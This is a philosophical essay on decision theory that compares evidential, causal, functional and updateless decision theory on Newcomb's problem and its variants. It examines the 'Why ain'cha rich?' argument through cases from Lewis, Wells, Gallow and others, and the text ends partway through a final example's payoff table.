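# Optimality in decision theory: whether a decision procedure should be judged by the rewards it earns

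## Decision theories, Newcomb's problem and what can be called optimal

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among options, given a description of the problem and the agent's beliefs and preferences. The rival theories agree in most ordinary cases. They disagree in a family of thought experiments in which a *predictor* forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs according to the forecast. Followers of some theories foreseeably leave these experiments with more money than followers of others. Many writers take this difference as evidence about which theory is right, while others deny that it is. Much of the dispute is about what "optimal" should mean and what kind of thing it describes.

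The main decision theories all use expected value. An agent lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome (its *utility*) by its probability, and adds up the products. She then takes the option with the highest total. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difficulty that arises when the choice affects the probabilities. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam or have fun instead. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she had fun; failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she had fun. Having fun is better whether she passes or fails, but studying makes her more likely to pass. If her chance of passing is 90% when she studies and 20% when she does not, then studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

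So the probabilities have to depend on the act somehow. Decision theorists disagree about which kind of dependence counts.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. The figures here come from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), and dollars stand in for utility.

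An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose forecasts have been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. He put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes, and she knows all of this.

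| | He expected one-boxing | He expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There are two short arguments about what to do in Newcomb's problem, and most people find one of them obvious. One is that people who take only box B nearly always find $1 million in it, while people who take both boxes nearly always find it empty, so the agent should take only box B. The other is that the contents of box B are already fixed, so taking both boxes gets the agent $1,000 more than she would otherwise have. The textbook chapter adds a friend who has seen inside box B and wants the agent to be rich. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend will hope the agent takes both, and the agent knows this without asking.

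Newcomb's problem needs a predictor who is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, which being "right 99% of the time" does not guarantee. If 99 people in every 100 take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody will be right 99% of the time, but he will be wrong about every one-boxer, and his forecasts will carry no information about who will choose which. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) states this condition along with several others that authors often leave implicit. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Nothing she knows privately, such as that she hated her decision theory course, gives her reason to think her own choice is easier or harder to forecast than other people's. She cares only about the money from this one episode, so she has no reason to build a reputation with future predictors.

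At these stakes, the two arguments conflict whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. Neal emphasizes this point, since people could build a modestly accurate predictor from ordinary statistics about who chooses what.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss the *transparent Newcomb problem*, a variant they credit to Drescher in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if he expected the agent to leave box A behind *upon seeing both boxes full*. The question is whether an agent who sees the million should leave the $1,000.

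Many people who would one-box in the original problem balk here.

### How the theories value an option

Here *a* is an option, *o* is a possible outcome, U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed so far, and P stands for her probabilities. Σ means "add up over all possible outcomes", and the upright bar means "given". Under each of the first three theories below, the agent should choose the option with the highest value, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The theories differ only in which probability they use.

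*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability:

> EDT value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *x*, *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *x*, *a*) is the probability of the outcome given what the agent has observed and given that she does *a*. The value measures how good the news would be that she had done *a*. (If she is already certain that she will not do *a*, the conditional probability is undefined and so is the value.)

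*Causal decision theory* (CDT) replaces "given that she does *a*" with an intervention:

> CDT value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *x*, do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

The notation do(*a*) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, the agent takes her causal model, sets her own act to *a* directly, updates everything the act affects, and leaves the rest unchanged. Causal decision theory has other formulations. David Lewis's, for example, averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the formulations agree about Newcomb's problem.

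*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also uses an intervention, but on a different thing. Write F for the agent's decision function, the mathematical rule that turns her beliefs and observations into a choice, and F(*x*) for its output when she has observed *x*. Then:

> FDT value of *a* = Σ P(*o* | do(F(*x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

The agent supposes that the function outputs *a*, then adjusts everything in that imagined situation that depends on the output, including her own act and the forecast of anyone who has worked out what the function will output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but it would be silly to imagine one showing a different answer while the other still shows 7336.

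The formulas also use *x* differently. EDT and CDT treat it as evidence, so the agent discards every possibility that conflicts with it, whereas FDT uses it only to identify which of the function's outputs she is now deciding. This makes no difference in the original Newcomb problem, where she observes nothing relevant, but it makes a large difference in the transparent version.

The FDT formula requires the agent to reason about what would happen if a mathematical falsehood were true. If F in fact outputs "take one box", then "F outputs 'take both'" is false in the same way as 6288 + 1048 = 3159. Schwarz objects, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, that on the usual understanding of such suppositions anything at all follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the box would be empty and that it would contain a million. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method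 for working out what depends on a function's output, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In their worked examples they draw the dependencies in by hand. That seems harmless in Newcomb's problem, where we are told that the forecast tracks the choice. It is less clear how far we can trust the formula in problems where we are told less about the dependencies.

An agent who follows *updateless decision theory* (UDT) considers every complete plan of the form "if I see this, do that; if I see the other, do the other", evaluates each plan using the beliefs she had before any observation, and follows the best one. Wei Dai's original version, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), was a little narrower. Its algorithm chose the best output for the particular input it had received, without explicitly updating probabilities. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*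 (McAllister 2011) sets out the later version, in which the agent scores all the plans first and then looks up what the winning plan prescribes.

### The sums

EDT uses the probability that box B contains the million conditional on the agent's choice, which is 0.99 if she takes only box B and 0.01 if she takes both.

> One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
>
> Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

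An EDT agent takes one box.

Under CDT, the act has no effect on what is in box B, so the probability that the box contains the million is the same whichever option the agent considers. Suppose she puts that probability at one half.

> One-boxing: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
>
> Two-boxing: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

A CDT agent takes both boxes. Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead at any probability, not just 50%.

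An FDT agent first supposes that her decision function outputs "take one box". Because the predictor is good at forecasting the function's output, the probability that box B is full is then 0.99. If the function instead outputs "take both", that probability is 0.01. The expected payoffs are the same as for EDT, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she takes one box.

An agent who knows she follows CDT can't reasonably keep thinking the million is there with probability 0.5. She knows that she will take both boxes and that the predictor is right about 99% of the people who do, so she should think the chance of a million is about 1%. Her causal values then become $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and she still takes both boxes.

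| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT, 50% chance of the million | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| CDT, 1% chance of the million | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |

EDT agents, FDT agents and a CDT agent who knows her own disposition all agree that a two-boxer can expect $11,000. EDT and FDT agents compare this with $990,000 and conclude that two-boxing is far worse. The CDT agent compares it with $10,000, because she thinks that if she had left box A alone, she would most likely have found the other box empty. It is hard to see how counting winnings could settle this disagreement, because it is about what a two-boxer would have received if she had taken only one box, and no one ever collects those hypothetical winnings.

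Neal thinks the usual CDT answer, taking both boxes, has an exception. In his view, a predictor could forecast human choices almost perfectly only by simulating the person's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, the agent could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation. Her choice might then cause the million to go into the box, so CDT too would favour taking one box. The standard calculation therefore assumes the agent is sure that she is the original, choosing after the predictor has finished.

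In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether box B contains $1,000,000 before choosing. When EDT and CDT agents see the money, they become certain that it is there, compare $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only box B, and take both. A competent predictor predicts this, so both agents will usually find box B empty.

The agent has four complete plans, since she may find box B full or empty and may take one box or two in each case. Assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time about what she would do if she saw both boxes full.

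| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value before she looks |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

A UDT agent adopts the plan in the top row. When she finds a million in front of her she leaves the $1,000 where it is, although she can see that taking it would cost her nothing. FDT leads to the same choice: if we assume that the agent would take both boxes on finding B empty, the formula gives $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it. (Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the version of FDT they prefer also compares whole plans. For the problems in their paper it makes no difference.)

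### Where EDT and FDT part in the other direction

FDT and EDT differ in the transparent problem because the agent learns something. They are also supposed to differ in an older case, the *smoking lesion*, where she learns nothing.

An agent is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smokers tend to get a fatal lung cancer, but in her world smoking does not cause it. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of people with the lesion get the cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

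If smoking reliably indicates the lesion, EDT gives the same expected values as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so the EDT agent refrains. The CDT agent smokes, since she likes smoking and it does not give her cancer. The FDT agent also smokes because, unlike Newcomb's predictor, the lesion does not forecast her decision. When she imagines her decision function giving a different output, she has no reason to imagine that her arteries would be different too. Only the FDT agent both takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in this one.

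It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this case, however. Defenders of EDT have a reply known as the *tickle defence*. The lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, and the agent can presumably feel whether she has that desire. Once she has taken it into account, smoking tells her nothing more about her arteries, so EDT gives smoking the higher value. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the case to support their view, call it badly confused. They argue that if the agent lived among people who all followed EDT, none of them would smoke, and the correlation that frightens her would not exist. The smoking lesion shows that the two formulas differ, but it is unclear whether it shows that EDT agents lose by following theirs.

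### An act, a policy, a procedure

So far "best" has described acts and plans. Given that both boxes are full, the CDT agent chooses the best act available to her, while the UDT agent has the best plan. "Best" could also describe the way of thinking that produces the acts. These three uses are easy to confuse, and an example without boxes may help separate them.

On the last day of term, a pupil hands his teacher an essay a day late because he forgot the date. Marking it would take ten minutes, the pupil would learn something from the comments, and no one else would hear of it. Considered as a single *act*, accepting the essay is best.

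A *policy* is a map from what the agent may observe to choices. Here it maps each excuse a pupil might offer to the teacher's answer. Pupils are fairly good at guessing what their teacher will tolerate, and if they expect her to forgive forgetfulness, many of them will forget. Perhaps the best policy is to accept late essays that come with a doctor's note and refuse all others, including those from pupils who forgot. The pupils' guess corresponds to the predictor's forecast because they make it before the teacher acts, and her act can't change it.

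A *procedure* is the computation that produces the choices. Suppose the teacher settles on the doctor's-note policy. She might apply it by glancing at the pupil's note, or she might lie awake over each case, reconsider her views on fairness, and reach the same answer by morning. Both procedures implement the same policy and lead to the same acts, but the second deprives her of sleep. Or suppose that half the notes are forgeries and that checking each one takes an hour on the telephone. Refusing every late essay would turn away pupils who were really ill, so it isn't the best policy, but it might still be her best procedure once her time and effort are counted.

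None of the formulas above ranks procedures in this last sense. EDT and CDT rank acts given what the agent now knows, and UDT ranks policies. An agent who follows FDT takes her decision function as given and asks which of its outputs would be best, so FDT does not rank decision functions, despite its name.

To compare the theories themselves, we need a further measure. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, suggests asking how well off people would be on average if an official could get a whole population to follow a given theory, for instance through schooling. The answer may depend on more than the acts that the theory leads to. In Sjölander's example, following CDT might make people so introspective that they became unhappy, even if their individual choices were excellent.

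Newcomb's problem is a less fanciful case in which a theory can affect its follower's fortunes other than through her act, because the predictor may respond to signs of how she thinks. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when we switch people from EDT to CDT. Sjölander shows that the CDT population does better on average if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is one in a thousand at our stakes. If the theory people follow completely determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and the EDT population is far richer. If the predictor goes only by things like age and education, which the official's campaign doesn't change, Δ is 0 and the CDT population is richer by $1,000 a head, though the predictor would probably not stay accurate. So even after choosing a measure, we need to know what the forecast responds to before we can say which theory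 does better.

Causal decision theorists can accept most of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, but irrational to one-box when the time comes to choose. This apparent paradox has the same structure as the teacher's problem, where the policy she should want to have conflicts with the act that would do the most good this afternoon.

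Everyone agrees that two-boxers foreseeably end up poorer than one-boxers. According to the *argument from riches*, usually put as the question "Why ain'cha rich?", this is a mark against the two-boxers' theory. A two-boxer may fault the problem instead, saying that the predictor pays people for being irrational. She is then questioning whether the problem is *fair*, which roughly means that the payoffs depend on what agents do or would do and not on the procedure that leads them to do it. Or she may fault the comparison, saying that the one-boxers had a million dollars available to them and she did not, so their winnings and hers don't show who chose better.

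## Whether richer agents show a better decision theory

Step by step, the argument from riches in Newcomb's problem is this:

1. People who take only box B leave with $990,000 on average.
2. People who take both boxes leave with $11,000 on average.
3. So one-boxers end up far richer, on average, than two-boxers.
4. The agent knows all this before she chooses.
5. So it is irrational for her to take both boxes.

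Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to give up CDT too. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend a version based on foresight. They argue that everyone can see that one-boxing has the higher average return, so it foreseeably does better, and CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes this version to attack its last step, the inference that the choice with the better average return is the rational one.

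The dispute is about whether foreseeably ending up richer shows that people choose better. That inference needs some support, since a lottery winner may still have been foolish to buy the ticket.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), considers two ways of supporting the inference from EDT agents' greater wealth to their rationality. The first adds the premise that a choice is rational exactly when it maximizes expected return. But a choice's expected return, in this sense, is its EDT value, so the premise amounts to EDT, and no causal decision theorist will grant it. Wells thinks it fairer to read the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which EDT agents are richer than CDT agents because EDT agents choose rationally and CDT agents don't. He accepts that EDT agents are richer but rejects this explanation.

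### What the two-boxers could have had

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave a rival explanation in 1978. If someone predicts behaviour very well and richly rewards the people he expects to act irrationally, irrational people will get rich. On this account, a typical two-boxer is poorer because she had only $1,000 available, all of which she took, whereas a typical one-boxer had $1,001,000 available and left $1,000 of it behind.

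Wells makes the point with a variant he calls *Bluecomb*. The boxes are the same, but the person who fills them ignores what the agent will choose and puts the million in the opaque box if he judges the agent's eyes to be blue. Blue, who has blue eyes, and Green, who has green eyes, play every month. Blue always takes only the opaque box, and Green always takes both. In nearly every month Blue makes $1,000,000 and Green makes $1,000. Yet Blue gives up $1,000 each time, and Green could not have done any better. Each of them knows the colour of her own eyes, so EDT and CDT agents alike would take both boxes here, and Blue's greater wealth does not show that they would be wrong.

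Suppose Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan. He forecasts one-boxing when he finds a certain neural property, which most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. Wells thinks this property is like Blue's eyes, because people who have it usually get a chance at the million and people who lack it usually don't.

Wells accepts that wealth can reveal good judgement. In a problem he calls *Coin Toss*, a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while people who pay lose $2,000 on average. This difference shows who chooses better because the coin gives both groups the same chances. Wells requires such equal opportunity, and he says Newcomb's problem doesn't provide it.

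One-boxers can answer that Bluecomb differs from Newcomb's problem in the respect that matters. Blue and Green know different things about themselves before they choose, whereas a one-boxer and a two-boxer can face the boxes with the same options, evidence and desires. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, takes a position like this in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Schwarz's blog post on the book, *Why ain'cha rich?*, reports that Ahmed concedes that two-boxing is best given whatever is in the box, but says that this "looks beside the point". Ahmed is impressed instead by the fact that people who attend to what would have happened otherwise do consistently worse than people who ignore it.

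Schwarz considers this relevant, since he thinks practical rationality is about making the best of one's situation. He compares the argument from riches to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich. That comparison works against the crude form of the argument, but I doubt it would persuade Ahmed, because a traveller normally knows how much money she has before she buys the ticket.

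*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* offers another argument against excusing two-boxers on the ground that they never had an opportunity to make more. In a Frankfurt case, a man decides by himself to do something while an onlooker stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Philosophers who use such cases typically say that the onlooker deprives him of the opportunity to do otherwise. According to the paper, anyone who accepts this can no longer give two-boxers this excuse. A causal decision theorist who doubts that the onlooker deprives the man of that opportunity can keep the excuse.

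### Lewis's standoff

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis gives the causal reply and then asks how much it achieves. He says two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there were no millions to be had when they chose. He calls the one-boxers' reward a *pre-reward* because it is in the box before they act and their act does not cause it.

Lewis denies that the two-boxers' poverty shows they are irrational. But he also asks whether one-boxers have to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral. Two-boxers would have a strong point if everyone had to agree that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor could arrange for irrational people to get rich and for rational people to expect this.

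He concludes, with regret, that one-boxers need not agree. By EDT's standard, a choice is rational if the agent expects that it alone will bring a large enough pre-reward. An EDT agent can miss the riches through bad luck, but she can't foresee, when she chooses, that the irrational option will pay more.

Lewis supports this with a story in which the predictor changes his policy. From now on he will leave the million if and only if he expects the agent to do something irrational *by EDT's standard*. If neither choice is irrational by that standard, he will never leave it. He is as accurate as before, and the agent knows his policy. It looks as though EDT agents will now be the ones who miss out on the million.

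Lewis argues that the story contradicts itself. Let *p* be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes only box B, and *q* her probability that it is there if she takes both boxes. The EDT value of one-boxing is then $1,000,000 × *p*, and that of two-boxing is $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. There are three possibilities.

- If *p* is less than *q* + 0.001, one-boxing is irrational by EDT's standard. The predictor therefore leaves the million for the people he expects to one-box, which makes *p* close to 1 and *q* close to 0. Then *p* is not less than *q* + 0.001.
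- If *p* equals *q* + 0.001, neither choice is irrational and he never leaves the million. Then *p* and *q* are both close to 0, without the difference of 0.001 that this case needs.
- If *p* is greater than *q* + 0.001, two-boxing is irrational. He leaves the million for expected two-boxers, which makes *q* close to 1 and *p* close to 0. Then *p* is not greater than *q* + 0.001.

Whatever we suppose, the announcement makes the "irrational" choice rational, so no predictor can carry out the policy.

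Lewis also answers the objection that an EDT agent in the new problem might think, "I'm going to do the rational thing, so there is almost certainly no million for me, so I may as well take both boxes and get my thousand." Two-boxing would then be rational by EDT's standard and still earn little, without contradiction. The proof wouldn't rule this out, because she gives one-boxing a probability of zero, which leaves *p* undefined. Lewis replies that someone who is still deliberating isn't yet certain what she will do. If she is certain, EDT no longer distinguishes a rational option from an irrational one in her situation. If she isn't, she must be unsure of her beliefs, her desires or the standard of rationality she will follow, and here the last is the most plausible. So we can't describe her as both deliberating and certain that she will do what EDT favours.

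He calls the result a standoff, because two-boxers can consistently deny that the one-boxers' millions prove anything, and one-boxers can consistently disagree. The proof, however, covers only a single choice with a reward attached to one of the options. It leaves open whether EDT agents could end up foreseeably poorer when they choose more than once or learn something along the way, and critics of EDT have looked for examples in such cases.

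### Riches as an argument against EDT

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, dismisses the argument from riches, partly with an example in which CDT agents seem to end up richer. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game the agent has to make one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. A perfect predictor tells her, before she bets, whether her bet will win or lose.

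An EDT agent who is told she will win her bet reasons that she will gain $2 if she backs the Red Sox and only $1 if she backs the Yankees. If she is told she will lose, she reasons that she will lose $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. So she always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70). A CDT agent with no opinion about which bet she will make treats the announcement as irrelevant to which team wins, so she backs the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

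Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, for reasons they take from Michael Dummett's discussion of when a belief in backward causation makes sense. They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells agrees that the example fails and explains what is wrong with the average. Before the predictor speaks, an EDT agent also expects the Yankees to be the better bet. Afterwards, she knows whether she will win or lose. Among people who know they will win, Red Sox backers make $2 and Yankees backers make $1. Among people who know they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. Whichever she hears, people in her position do better by backing the Red Sox. We get the 70-cent loss only if we combine the bet she makes after the announcement with the odds she gave before it.

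Wells also finds a problem with the case for CDT. Suppose the predictor tells a CDT agent that she will lose her bet, and she knows that she tends to back the Yankees. She should infer that the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox look better. But if she then expects to back the Red Sox, the Yankees look better again. So a CDT agent who knows how she decides can't expect to back the Yankees every time, and the steady gain of 70 cents disappears.

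Schwarz accepts that EDT agents don't "foreseeably" do worse in Ahmed's sense, which depends on the information the agent has when she chooses. But he asks why that sense is the relevant one, since measuring a choice by its expected payoff given that information is the same as applying EDT. Anyone watching the season would see the EDT agents lose money, just as anyone watching Newcomb's problem would see the two-boxers leave with $1,000.

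Wells builds a case of his own, *Newcomb Coin Toss*, to avoid these troubles. The box is the one from Coin Toss, with a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and a fair coin settles which. As before, the agent may take it for free or buy it for $3,000. But once the contents are in the box, a predictor forecasts which she will do and sets a light:

| | He expects her to take it for free | He expects her to buy it |
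|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | On or off, by coin toss |
| Invoice in the box | On or off, by coin toss | Light off |

Before she decides about the box, the agent can either look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to look.

Assume that the predictor is never wrong, though the result also holds if he is 99% accurate. When an EDT agent sees that the light is on, she reasons that if she buys, the predictor expected her to buy, in which case the light can be on only if the box contains the cheque. Buying therefore means a certain gain of $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the cheque is twice as likely as the invoice, so her expected gain is only ⅔ × $6,000 − ⅓ × $4,000, or about $2,667, and she buys. With the light off, taking the box for free means a certain loss of $4,000, while buying means an expected loss of about $3,667 (⅓ × $3,000 − ⅔ × $7,000), so she buys in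 this case too.

So if she looks, she will pay $3,000 for a box she could have had for free. Before she looks, she can see that this is a bad plan, because buying the box has an expected value of −$2,000 and taking it for free has an expected value of $1,000. An EDT agent who knows she would pay if she looked therefore pays the $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, then takes the box for free, losing an average of $1,000 a round. A CDT agent takes the box for free whether or not she looks and whatever the light shows, since paying can't change the contents. She gains an average of $1,000 a round.

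A coin toss determines the contents before the predictor acts, so both agents get the cheque equally often. Wells concludes that in this case the best explanation of the difference in wealth is that CDT agents choose better.

An EDT agent could avoid the loss if she could bind herself in advance to look at the light and still take the box for free, so perhaps her inability to bind herself explains her poverty. Wells replies that this inability can't explain why EDT agents do worse than CDT agents, because CDT agents can't bind themselves either and still make money.

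Ahmed's reply, published in 2020, is harder to dismiss. He says the comparison isn't like for like, because when one agent pays the fee and the other does not, they have different evidence about what they will go on to do. The EDT agent knows that she will follow EDT after seeing the light, and the CDT agent knows that she will follow CDT. Weatherson answers that this objection would also rule out comparing the agents' winnings in Newcomb's problem, which would ruin the original argument from riches. There, the CDT agent thinks she has an empty box in front of her and the EDT agent thinks hers is full. Ahmed might respond that two people can begin to think about Newcomb's problem with the same beliefs and come to differ only as they make up their minds, whereas Wells's agents must differ from the start. I think that distinction is real, but it makes his case depend on exactly when we compare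 the agents' beliefs.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, side with Ahmed about Wells's case and offer another. John's captors toss a fair coin and will free him if it lands heads or torture him if it lands tails. Meanwhile, in each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green. Each flash has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails, and a 90% chance of being green if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will be red. His captors erase his memory between the rounds, so he can't tell which round he is in, and he is sure that he would decide the same way each time he saw red.

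John sees red. Paying can't affect the coin. But if he is someone who doesn't pay, the red light means torture is 90% likely. If he is someone who pays, he may have rigged the flash in the earlier round, so it is weaker evidence of tails. With an added detail about the brightness of the lights, which avoids a controversy about how to update on repeated experiences, the probability of torture is about 86.7% if he pays. John cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so by EDT's standard he should pay, whereas CDT and FDT agents keep their money.

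People who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and they also lose $1 or $2 whenever they see red, an average of $1.09 each, counting those who never see it. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that, by Ahmed and Price's reasoning, EDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. They don't need to reject any premise of the argument from riches, because they use the whole argument against EDT.

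An evidentialist could still object that Isaacs and Levinstein should count occasions of seeing red rather than people. Torture follows 90% of the red flashes that non-payers see, but only 86.7% of those that payers see. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge this difference, and say that payers produce it by giving themselves extra bad news. That seems right to me, because it is hard to see why a prisoner should care about the ratio of tortures to red flashes when he can improve it only by arranging more red flashes. But the evidentialist's defence has the same form as Ahmed and Price's answer about the baseball bets, since both take the average over people who have just received the same information.

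### Who faces the same choice

Comparing agents' winnings shows who chose better only if their circumstances were otherwise alike. Since different choices lead to different results, we might require the circumstances to be alike in everything except the agents' decisions and whatever those decisions *make a difference to*.

This condition deals with Bluecomb, since no agent's choice makes a difference to her eyes. But it isn't neutral in Newcomb's problem, where its verdict depends on what "making a difference" means. If it means causing, the agent's choice makes no difference to what is in box B, so one-boxers and two-boxers face different circumstances and the comparison is unfair. If it means providing evidence, the choice does make a difference to the contents, and the comparison is fair. CDT and EDT disagree about whether to care about causes or evidence, so the argument from riches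 works only for someone who has already rejected CDT's answer.

A parallel argument for CDT fails in the same way, because its commonsense premise supports the conclusion only if we read it as CDT's defenders do. We often tell a friend not to bother with something because it won't make a difference, so it may seem obvious that rational choice depends on the difference our acts make. But CDT follows from this only if "making a difference" means causing something.

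Schwarz reaches a similar verdict by asking when two people face "the same choice". For Ahmed, they do if they know the same things when they choose, and by that standard one-boxers outperform two-boxers. Schwarz also requires every relevant fact outside their control to be the same, including what is in the box, which puts two-boxers $1,000 ahead every time. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, we could also compare everyone who enters the room, whatever they then see. FDT agents, who usually find the million and leave the thousand, then do better than both EDT and CDT agents. An EDT agent will want to object that the FDT agents had more money in front of them, but CDT agents make the same objection about her. Schwarz admits that he can't defend his own standard without begging the question, and he thinks his opponents can't defend theirs without doing so either.

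Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden agree that the original argument ends in deadlock, but think a different example resolves it. Houdini, a perfect predictor, fills crates A, B and C according to which one he expects the agent to take. People who take A leave with $1,000,000 and people who take C leave with nothing. Hare and Hedden argue that a CDT agent will still take C. If Houdini expected A, B contains more than A, and otherwise A and B contain the same, so she rules out A. Houdini will have foreseen that, so he expected either B or C. If he expected B, C contains more than B, and if he expected C, they contain the same, so she rules out B as well and takes C.

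In Newcomb's problem, each side can cite a comparison that favors its own choice, but in Houdini's game no comparison favors C. If we hold the contents of the crates fixed, people who take C only tie with everyone else, because all three of their crates were empty. Hare and Hedden conclude that there is no stalemate here. But the CDT agent needs only a tie to say that she could not have done better. To show that she was irrational, we have to compare her with people whose crates were full, and she regards that comparison as unfair for the same reason as before. I think the example makes her position look less comfortable, but it doesn't supply the missing neutral argument.

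### Wealth held and wealth created

A causal decision theorist could respond by denying that rational choice has any connection with riches. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) looks for a connection that causal decision theorists can accept. The paper is a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Erica thinks a choice is irrational if people who repeatedly choose the alternative earn more on average. Chloe thinks this gives one-boxers credit for money that the predictor put in the box.

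She first proposes to judge a choice by how the alternative would have done in the circumstances the agent can expect, given that the agent makes that choice. In Newcomb's problem, this test favours two-boxing. But it fails in a game where a predictor who is 80% reliable puts $100 behind whichever of two doors he expects the agent not to open. An agent who opens the black door can expect $20 on average, and should think that the white door would have given $80 on average. The reverse holds for an agent who opens the white door, so the test makes both choices irrational.

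After two more failed attempts, Chloe settles on comparing how much each choice *squanders*, meaning what the alternative would have earned in the circumstances she can expect, minus what her own choice earns there. If the result is negative, her choice has created wealth. She now thinks an option is irrational if it squanders more than the alternative does. Each door squanders $60, so she may open either. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing squanders $1,000 and two-boxing creates $1,000, so she takes both boxes although she expects to leave with less. Gallow thus judges how well people choose by the wealth they create, rather than the wealth they end up with.

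His proposal has a drawback, which he illustrates with an example. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected the agent to take Y, and nothing if he expected her to take X. People who take X average $10, and people who take Y get $20. But someone who takes X squanders only $10, while someone who takes Y squanders $70, because X would have given her $90 on average. Chloe therefore recommends X, and her followers end up with half as much money as Erica's followers. Erica finds this silly. Chloe replies that some situations predictably leave rational people worse off, which is roughly what Gibbard and Harper said at the start. Her measure lets a causal decision theorist count her choice as a success even when she ends up poorer. An evidentialist has no reason to adopt it, since it depends on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently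 while the predictor's forecast stayed the same.

Weatherson attacks the argument from riches with a game in which a follower of Gallow's theory ends up richer than an EDT agent. A fair coin lands, and only the agent sees it. She says "Up" or "Down" aloud, and a predictor then guesses how the coin fell. Before the game he forecast, almost perfectly, what she would say on heads and what she would say on tails. If he expects the same word either way, he learns nothing from it and guesses at random. He also guesses at random if he expected the same word either way and she says the other. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are these:

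| Coin | She says | He guesses heads | He guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

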